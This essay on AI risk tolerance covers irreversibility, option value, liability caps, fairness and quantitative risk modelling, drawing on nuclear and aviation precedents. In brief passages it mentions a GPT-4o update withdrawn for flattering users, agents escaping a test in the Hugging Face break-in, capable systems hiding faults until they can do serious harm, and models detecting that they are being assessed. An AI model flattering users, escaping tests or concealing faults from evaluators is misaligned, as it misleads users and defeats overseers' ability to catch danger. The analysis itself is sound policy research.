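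The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and about 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute has a clear interest in the result, and the 64% combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The wording also leaves open what would count as proof, so someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could give the same answer as someone who would accept none. The survey is evidence that most Americans don't endorse a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept.

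Democracies already use collective decisions in place of individual consent. People who live near a nuclear reactor didn't each agree to it, but they could vote for the legislature that allowed it. Regulators also limit the risk to each person, because otherwise the majority could put an unlimited burden on a few neighbours. The vote is still necessary, because a limit alone would leave the decision to officials or companies.

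Neither part applies easily to a global AI catastrophe. Congress could authorise the use of AI in American hospitals, but it could hardly consent to a risk of extinction on behalf of the roughly 96% of people who aren't American. An agreement between many governments would come closer to consent, although it would be weak evidence of what people want in countries without free elections.

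## Whether irreversible harm calls for a stricter tolerance

Voters who regret allowing a risk can elect a government that forbids it, but the new government can't repair permanent harm. Many people therefore want a stricter tolerance for AI risks that could cause irreversible harm. As Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversibility* (2010), every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can turn back time. Some people use the word more narrowly, for decisions that remove the flexibility to act on later discoveries, and others for the loss of something unique, such as a species. Uniqueness makes a loss worse, so it is part of severity. Lost flexibility is a separate reason for caution and can apply to harms of any size.

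### The value of being able to choose later

Economists worked out the argument from flexibility in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government that could develop a wilderness before knowing how much people would come to value it. The government could still develop the land later if it waited, but it couldn't restore the wilderness after developing it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners make irreversible decisions too often if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average. This is true even of risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome.

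Arrow and Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to what such planners leave out, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain how to calculate it in *Quasi-Option Value*. It is the difference between what two governments can expect to gain if both leave the land alone for now, but only one will learn how valuable the wilderness is before deciding again. It is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. Planners should subtract it from the value of developing now only if they haven't already allowed for learning.

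Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value measures what information is worth to someone who has already chosen to wait, which is different from its value to the decision as a whole. Quasi-option value can therefore be positive even when going ahead at once is the better choice. If nothing would be learned by waiting, it is zero, however permanent the harm.

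### A two-period example

Suppose deploying a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability p the technology is bad, in which case deploying it also causes an irreversible harm of 100. Everyone finds out after the first period whether it is bad.

1. Deploying now gives 20 − 100p on average. Someone who forgets about the learning will deploy if this is above zero, which means for any p below 20%.
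2. Waiting gives up the first benefit but avoids the harm. The technology turns out to be good with probability 1 − p and then brings 10, so waiting is worth 10(1 − p).
3. Deploying now is better only if 20 − 100p is more than 10(1 − p), which means that p must be below 10/90, or 11.1%.
4. If waiting also has a cost of 5 that nobody can recover, it is worth only 10(1 − p) − 5, and the limit rises to 15/90, or 16.7%.

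Suppose p is 15%, and leave aside any extra losses from waiting. Deploying now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. If we learned nothing by waiting, deploying in the second period would lose 5 on average, so we would not deploy and waiting would be worth zero. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.5. If p is 5%, the quasi-option value is still 4.5, but deploying now is worth 15 and waiting only 9.5. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible step can be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the value of going ahead, but sometimes not by enough to change the decision.

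The limit falls to 11.1% because the harm is irreversible, not just because it is severe. If the bad technology instead did harm of 50 in each period of use, the total would still be 100, but people could withdraw the technology after the first period and avoid half the harm. The limit would then be 20% again. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because every figure is a plain average.

The option to wait roughly halves the limit here because waiting means losing half the benefits. The effect is stronger for a technology with a long useful life. With ten periods of use and a harm of 1,000, someone who ignored the chance to learn would accept a risk of up to 10%, but someone who could learn the truth by waiting one period should accept at most 1.1%.

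Economists have disagreed about how far this result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most of them recognised, though it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

### Precedents that assume recovery

A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but the aviation industry can recover from it. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and engineers designed later aircraft to resist it. In 2019 regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it fly again only after Boeing changed the plane's software. Carmakers also recall cars when accidents reveal a fault.

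The tolerances for aircraft and cars depend on this ability to learn and repair. The British authority derived the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft failures from a record of past accidents. Anyone who uses that figure for AI also assumes that, after the first disaster, investigators will find the cause and regulators will be able to take the systems out of use.

The assumption is reasonable for some AI harms. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. Some users may have acted on bad advice before then, but the company could stop the harm and study what had gone wrong. A tolerance taken from cars or aircraft could suit harms like this.

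A system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model. It can offer the model through its own service first and publish the parameters later, but not the other way around. In 2019, OpenAI delayed full publication of its language model GPT-2, releasing it in four stages over nine months and watching for misuse between them. Society may still recover from the harm a published model does, for instance by repairing the software that criminals attack with it, but the developer can't fix the copies other people hold.

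A foreign species released into the wild may be a better precedent for published parameters than an aircraft. Australia released cane toads in 1935 to eat the beetles in its sugar cane, and it has never managed to get rid of them. Because agencies that introduce insects to control a pest can't correct a mistake after the release, they now test the insects in quarantine first to check that they won't attack other species.

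Extinction allows no recovery, which is a reason for a strict limit apart from the number of deaths. Even aviation's strictest tolerance depends on someone investigating the first accident and learning from it, and nobody could do that after an extinction.

### When delay is irreversible too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. His separate principle for catastrophes can justify special precautions against the worst case. Some harms fall under only one of these principles, such as a catastrophic flood whose damage can be repaired, or the permanent but not catastrophic loss of one beetle species. Human extinction would fall under both.

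Sunstein also recognises that precautions can be irreversible. A country that cuts its emissions can't recover what it spent if climate change turns out to be milder than expected. The OECD makes a similar point about policy costs in general, and mentions fishing fleets as investments that are hard to convert to another use. If both action and delay cause permanent losses, irreversibility alone isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

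Delaying AI could do permanent harm in at least two ways. People could die whom an earlier cure would have saved, which is why Bostrom recommends only a short pause in most of his cases. A rival could also gain a permanent lead. In the two-period example, a permanent loss from waiting raises the limit from 11.1% back towards 20%, which it reaches when the loss is 8. Waiting would then be worth nothing at a risk of 20%, so the option to wait would no longer make the tolerance stricter.

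The deaths are irreversible, but a rival's lead may not be. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that rivals can match a frontier model within months, which suggests that a company or country that falls behind can usually catch up. A lead would be permanent if the first developer of a very powerful system could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. People who expect this have a stronger case against a unilateral pause, but not against one that all the leading developers join.

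### Whether waiting or using teaches more

The example assumes that people discover the danger whether or not they deploy the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. For example, biologists can study the medicinal value of rainforest plants without cutting the forest down. With dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, as when an oil company drills to see whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, but accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

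The table shows the highest p at which deploying now is the best choice in the example. In the last column, the bad technology causes harm of 50 in each period of use, and the harm stops when people withdraw it.

| What reveals the danger | Permanent harm of 100 | Harm that stops on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, within the two periods | 20% | 20% |
| The passage of time | 11.1% | 20% |
| Only use of the technology | 20% | 33% |

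Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the row for the passage of time. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, the new technology does damage in every sector still using it, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which accounts for the chance that the sector can't switch back.

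They illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, that half the sectors can't switch back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then lowers the 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

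In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower in the second case because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefit when output is growing fast.

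The slowdown applies mainly to dangerous uses. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the safest sector switches after about 9 years instead of 18 when the technology grows faster, while the most dangerous one switches after about 59 years instead of 43. Private companies would all switch too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

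Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches different advice by changing the assumption about learning. In his model people discover harm only through use, and their chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If people can withdraw a harmful technology, they should adopt it quickly, even at some risks that would otherwise be too high. In the table, the limit for this case is 33% instead of 20%. (Gans's draft has a sign error in the formula for this limit, which would make it 50%.)

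If adoption is permanent, Gans's advice depends on how people assess the technology at the start. Those who expect it to do more good than harm should hold back somewhat, in case they learn that they were wrong. Those who expect slightly more harm than good may want to adopt a little of it to find out whether they are right. With a benefit of 10, a harm of 50 per period and a 20% chance of harm, the expected harm equals the benefit, and the best choice is to adopt the technology in half the economy.

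Neither assumption about learning suits every AI harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after approval. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students do when a chatbot can write their essays. The sepsis tool passed its maker's tests but failed in hospitals, so only use revealed its flaw. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse.

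Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, most of which society could survive and respond to. His argument doesn't extend to a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would survive to use what was learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption also fits this case poorly. If the danger comes from a kind of system that nobody has built, we learn very little about it from 20 years without a disaster, and the 20% should hardly fall.

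A small trial may avoid this problem. Suppose people deploy the technology in the example to a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the benefit and, if the technology is bad, a tenth of the permanent harm. If the trial reveals whether the technology is harmful, it is worth running at any risk below about 58%, because the technology can bring its full benefit later if it proves safe. But Gans assumes that a trial this small would have only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm, which would make it far less useful. A trial also doesn't protect people if a single copy of a system could cause the whole harm.

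### What evidence would settle the question

How much people learn during a pause matters more than how long it lasts. In the two-period example, suppose that waiting has only a 75% chance of exposing a bad technology, and that people deploy it if they find nothing wrong. The limit for deploying immediately then rises from 11.1% to 14.8%. If that chance of exposure is below about 56%, the limit returns to 20%, and the option to wait no longer calls for a stricter limit.

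Nobody has measured this chance for frontier AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while experts developed shared safety rules. The laboratories did not stop, so we don't know what the pause would have produced. The American pause on funding for gain-of-function research is a better test, though it comes from another field. It lasted just over three years and led to a new review framework and the Gryphon study, which compared the risks of different experiments but did not establish the overall chance of a pandemic.

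AI companies could supply some of the evidence. They already spend months testing a model between training and release. If they published the date they found each serious flaw, researchers could compare the number found in each month of testing with the number found only after release. A high rate of discovery before release would support Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait. If users found most of the flaws, that would support Gans's position for any harm that society can recover from.

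It also matters whether small failures come before large ones. If they do, developers can increase a model's abilities gradually and treat each minor accident as a warning, as aircraft engineers do. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that they do, because it showed that agents could escape from a test before they could do global damage. But a more capable system might hide its faults until it could do serious harm. A period without accidents would then make people more confident while the danger grew.

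Researchers could use existing models to test whether the faults in weaker ones predict how stronger ones will fail. Accurate predictions over several generations would justify a looser tolerance for gradual deployment. If serious faults kept appearing without earlier signs, developers would have to find the danger by other means before deploying at all.

Waiting alone seldom produces this knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information about a risk usually comes from research that someone has chosen to do and fund. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development should therefore say who will do the research, which systems they will be allowed to study, and what finding would end the pause.

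## Whether it matters that some gain while others bear the risk

A pause in AI development would cost the shareholders of AI companies a lot of money, while a farmer who never uses AI might lose little and be safer. Many people think an activity that enriches one group by endangering another deserves a stricter risk tolerance. Others think the unfairness is a reason to compensate the second group, not to change the tolerance.

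### Three roles and seven questions

In 2007 Hansson and a fellow philosopher, Hélène Hermansson, proposed a way to analyse such cases. They gave each person up to three roles: decision-maker, beneficiary and risk-exposed. A driver who speeds to catch a train has all three, while a pedestrian on the same road is only exposed. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list the seven questions that Hermansson and Hansson would ask about any risk:

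1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people exposed decide on their own exposure?
5. Do they have all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

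None of the questions requires estimating a probability. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand use them to examine plans for small reactors in Indonesia. The country has never had a commercial nuclear plant and is considering an untried design from a Singapore-based company. Answering the questions shows that Indonesians would bear the risk of a first trial, even if nobody can yet calculate the size of that risk.

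*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) includes a step in which the analyst looks for troubling combinations of roles. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues single out two: people who decide and benefit without comparable exposure to the risk, and people who are only exposed to it. They found both in rollups, which make cryptocurrency transactions cheaper by processing them in bundles. In 86% of the 129 projects they examined, the operators could change the software without giving users time to withdraw their money. Users benefit from lower fees, but Ishmaev and colleagues observe that someone who saves a little on one transaction while risking a large deposit is hardly better off than someone who is only exposed. A person who saves a few minutes with a chatbot and shares in the risk of a global catastrophe is in a similar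 position.

The table applies the seven questions to four activities.

| Question | Nuclear plant | Commercial flight | Vaccine | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the exposed benefit? | Yes, but neighbours get the same electricity as people far away | Passengers do, people under the flight path may not | Yes | Users do, others may gain little |
| 2. Is the split fair? | Disputed near the site | Mostly | Mostly, while the disease is a threat | Disputed |
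| 3. Can compensation help? | Up to a point | Yes, though not for the dead | Partly, through injury schemes | For limited harms only |
| 4. Do the exposed decide? | Through elections and planning inquiries | Passengers do | Usually the patient or a parent | Only on their own use |
| 5. Are they informed? | Largely, apart from security matters | Largely | Largely, from trials and monitoring | Partly, mostly by the developer |
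| 6. Is anyone left out? | Future people, who inherit the waste | People on the ground | Infants, whose parents decide | Most non-users and all future people |
| 7. Does the decision-maker gain? | The operator does, the licensing body doesn't | The airline does, the safety regulator doesn't | The maker does, the drug regulator doesn't | The developer does, and it usually has the final say |

AI differs most from the other hazards on the last question. Airlines and vaccine makers also profit from exposing people to risk, but an official with no share in the profits can refuse them permission. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system risk being dominated by that person. They also adopt Hansson's broad definition of a beneficiary, which can include anyone spared the expense of preventing the risk. An AI company that skips a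 month of testing to save money is a beneficiary in this sense, even if the model never makes a profit.

### A ceiling for each person

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across a population, so a large gain for one person can offset a danger to another. At the opposite extreme, a rule that every exposed person must benefit on balance would let anyone who gains nothing block a dam or a railway. Britain's Health and Safety Executive takes a position in between. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes an equity criterion, under which everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection. In practice this means a ceiling on the risk to any one person, whatever the benefit to everyone else.

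Suppose a factory makes a drug that saves 100 lives a year but exposes each of ten neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death. On average, one neighbour would die every 100 years, so the factory easily passes a cost-benefit test. It would still fail the equity criterion, because each neighbour's risk is ten times the British limit for the public. The owner would have to make the factory safer or move the neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles likewise require both that a nuclear facility bring an overall benefit and that no individual bear an unacceptable risk.

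The ceiling doesn't depend on whether the neighbours gain anything, so a company can still impose a risk just below it on people who get nothing in return. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would therefore reword the agency's principle on overall benefit to require that some of the benefit, in money or in kind, reach the people living near the plant.

Such a ceiling is also too weak to be the only limit on extinction risk, because it doesn't account for how many people would die at once.

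Offering people compensation for a risk can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby. About 51% said yes, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added an offer of yearly payments. Some residents may have seen the money as a bribe, or as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also mention the worry about bribery and suggest offering social benefits instead.

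### The cap on nuclear liability

Liability compensates people after an accident, so the payment doesn't look like a bribe. But the largest accidents may cost more than any company can pay. The American nuclear industry faced this problem before it built its first commercial plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that electricity companies largely refused to enter the market without affordable insurance. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, but insurers would cover only $60 million.

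Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Nuclear plant operators had to buy the available insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The law capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, which was 8% of the worst-case damage estimated in the government's own study. Claims went to the operator's insurance whichever company had caused the accident, so victims would not have to work out whom to sue.

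Operators have since taken over most of the government's share. They now carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident cost more than that, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if that runs out but has not committed to any amount, so victims and taxpayers would bear the losses beyond it.

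The American system has coped with a small accident, Three Mile Island, after which insurers paid about $71 million. A large accident could far exceed the American limit. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which is more than four times that limit. European countries that follow the Paris Convention have a lower minimum than the United States. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the convention's three layers of compensation as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from member countries jointly.

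People living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court. A federal judge agreed that the law unfairly made accident victims bear the losses from an activity that benefited all of society. In 1978 the Supreme Court reversed his ruling, holding that Congress could reasonably use a cap to encourage nuclear power, and that an assured fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might go bankrupt. An unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth very little, which supports the Court's second reason.

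Several proposals for AI copy parts of this system. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that frontier developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes and should have to insure against it. Strict liability means that victims don't have to prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could reward AI companies for meeting documentation standards certified by a federal body, though they acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm itself. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that insurers and courts would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

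The cap on nuclear liability also weakens the operator's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but with a $16 billion cap the industry would pay only $160,000 of it. Insurers look carefully at each reactor site when they set a price, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, but policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses, so they don't have a full financial reason to prevent the worst accidents either. The NRC makes up for this with licences and inspections. If a government capped AI companies' liability without having a body to license them, it would remove much of their reason to be careful.

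### Who gains from AI

Some of the gain from AI goes to a small group. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A global catastrophe would kill them too, which gives them a reason for caution. But they stand to gain far more than most people if the technology succeeds, so they could rationally accept a risk that others would refuse.

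Two people who are neither reckless nor selfish could accept very different risks from AI because they would gain different amounts if it succeeded. Suppose a person's life is worth 1 now, 0 if they die, and 1 + b if AI succeeds. If p is the risk of death, going ahead is worth it to that person when (1 − p)(1 + b) is more than 1, so the highest risk they could accept is b/(1 + b). A founder whose life would become 50% better has a b of 0.5 and could accept a 33% risk of dying, while a farmer whose life would become 1% better could accept a risk of about 1%.

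There is also strong evidence that most of the benefit goes to users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what American users gain from generative AI beyond what they pay. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The leading companies' American revenue from these products in 2024 was about $7 billion, so on these figures users got more than 90% of the total. This fits the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

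Survey answers about giving up a free product are uncertain, and revenue in 2024 is a poor guide to what developers may earn if AI replaces a large share of paid work. Even so, it is hard to argue that only the companies benefit. There is better support for the complaint that many people are left out altogether. OpenAI's 1.2 billion users are about one person in seven. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. The International Telecommunication Union counted 2.2 billion people without internet access that year, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries, and an engineered pandemic would still reach them. Some poorer workers have also been harmed directly. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyans earning less than $2 an hour had read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that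 OpenAI could train a filter.

Experts see a similar mismatch between exposure and control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and let them read each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. They estimated that, even with practical safeguards, the concentration of power had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, as did rising inequality and unemployment. However, a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, which is much less than a global disaster. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm and responsibility, so their results don't show whether the most vulnerable people also gain the most.

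### When compensation can repair the unfairness

For many AI harms, compensating the people who lose out is a better response to unequal gains than setting a stricter risk limit. If a faulty model costs a shop its savings, the developer can repay the shop. If AI makes investors rich and some workers poor, a government can tax the investors and support the workers. A stricter limit could take the product away from users who benefit without giving anything to the people who lose out.

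This answer weakens as the harm grows. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. If an accident that cost $10 million had carried a one in 10,000 chance of costing $10 trillion, the court could add $1 billion in damages, the expected loss from that risk. The company would then pay for some of the danger while it was still solvent. But this works only if small accidents happen first and courts can estimate the chance of the larger one.

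Compensation would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A defender of compensation could suggest paying people in advance for bearing the risk. At the American value of $10 million per life, a one in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction would require paying each person about $10,000 a year. For 340 million Americans that is $3.4 trillion, or more than a tenth of the country's economic output, and people in other countries would need to be paid too. At a yearly risk of one in a million, the payment would be $10 per person.

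Advance payment therefore works only if the risk is already small, and it can't compensate people who haven't been born. The average user in Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey gains nearly $1,200 a year, which on the same valuation would offset a yearly risk of about one in 8,500. A person who gains nothing from AI has nothing to offset any risk. Unequal benefits therefore support a stricter tolerance for extinction risk than the average gain would suggest. Nobody can correct the unfairness after an extinction, so whoever sets the tolerance has to account for it beforehand. This is a reason not to use the average gain, which could look good even if a few people gained enormously and most died, but it doesn't give the person who gains least a veto.

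### People who might gain most from a looser tolerance

A strict tolerance could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Rich countries already have plenty of doctors and teachers, so a cheap AI doctor or teacher may be worth more to a village that has neither. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 patient visits and reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference in whether patients felt better, and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but the fall in errors is encouraging. If regulators in Washington or Brussels blocked such a tool to avoid a small risk, much of the harm would fall on Kenyan patients, who would have had no say in the decision.

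This is a strong objection to strict limits on useful products with ordinary risks. It is a weaker objection to a strict limit on catastrophic risk, because the Nairobi clinics used a model that already existed. To justify a riskier model, its developer would have to show that it could do something for poorer patients that safer models couldn't.

The benefits may also arrive late. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, although millions there needed it. A developer that cites the world's poor as a reason to accept more risk should be willing to commit in advance to prices they can afford.

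Future people may gain even more from AI than poor people alive now, but their interests favour caution. Someone born in 2150 would lose very little if a cure for cancer arrived in 2045 instead of 2035, but human extinction in 2035 would prevent them from ever being born. The case for haste therefore rests mainly on people alive today who might die before the benefits reach them.

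## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to use a borrowed number

A risk tolerance is usable only alongside an estimate of the same risk in the same units. Suppose every government agreed that an AI company may impose at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of catastrophe. If one company estimated its own risk at one in 10 million and a critic estimated it at one in ten, governments couldn't tell whether the company was within the limit without knowing which estimate was closer to the truth.

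A rough estimate can be enough to show that a risk exceeds the limit. If the best figure is one in 1,000 and could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the true risk lies between one in ten and one in 100,000, which is still above a limit of one in a million. Precision matters more when the estimate is close to the limit. An estimate that leaves out some of the ways harm could happen can show that a company exceeds the limit, but not that it meets it.

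### How nuclear engineers learned to estimate

When the United States began licensing power reactors in the 1950s, its experts could only guess at the risk. For a 1957 government study of a worst-case accident, their estimates of the yearly chance of a major release from a large reactor ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

The first serious calculation of reactor risk was the Reactor Safety Study, published by the NRC in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, used event trees and fault trees, which nobody had applied on that scale before, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to the broken valves,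 power cuts and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails in a tenth of those cases, then the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years and a large release happens once in a million.

That multiplication assumes the failures are independent. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled many safety systems together.

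Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called the error bounds "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

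Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had ranked small leaks and human error as bigger dangers. The accident revived interest in the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment. In 1988 the NRC told operators to search their own plants for similar weaknesses, and in 1990 it published assessments of five plants with explicit ranges of uncertainty. In 1995, 20 years after the study, it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment to supplement its engineering rules.

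The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times Rasmussen's figure. The comparison is rough, because his team studied only two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design.

### How aviation did it

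The British aviation authority already knew roughly how often airliners crashed when it worked out the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour. But nobody can test a system directly against that figure, because being 95% confident of meeting it would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

Manufacturers instead measure the parts, which fail more often, and combine the results. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Accident investigators find out where such calculations went wrong. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

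American aviation regulators make an exception for software. They don't ask for its probability of failure, because nobody can calculate one from the failure rates of its parts. Instead, they require a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of a fault get worse. AI is also software, so this exception makes it harder to justify applying aviation's number to AI.

The order was less clear in nuclear power. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit that tied the size of a radioactive release to its frequency, although nobody had yet produced a risk assessment of a whole plant that could be compared with it. The NRC issued trial safety goals in 1983 and adopted the final version in 1986, eleven years after the Reactor Safety Study. Regulators in both industries licensed the first machines without a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, and neither industry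 offers an example of a regulator enforcing such a limit before anyone could estimate the risk.

### AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

The most developed method for AI comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack.
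3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick indicators, such as scores on a test of hacking skill, that should track how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each value.
6. Combine the answers by drawing many random values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of possible harm.

Suppose 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attack has four steps that must all succeed, each step has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. About 31 attacks succeed, causing $31 million of damage. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 60%, the damage rises to $65 million, and at 70% it rises to $120 million. A disagreement of ten percentage points about each step therefore nearly doubles the estimated damage.

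The steps may also depend on one another, as the safety systems at Browns Ferry did. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independence, although an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. In the example, if success at the first step guaranteed success at the rest, half of all attacks without AI would succeed, instead of one in 16. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

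Experts are also scarce. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to cybercrime, with nine specialists estimating AI's effect for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers experimented with estimates from language models and had one expert check them for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are, especially if more capable ones can tell that they are taking part in an assessment.

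Even a rough numerical prediction is much easier to check than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change, reviewers can go back and look for the mistake. Such checks work best for cybercrime, which happens constantly, though incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI.

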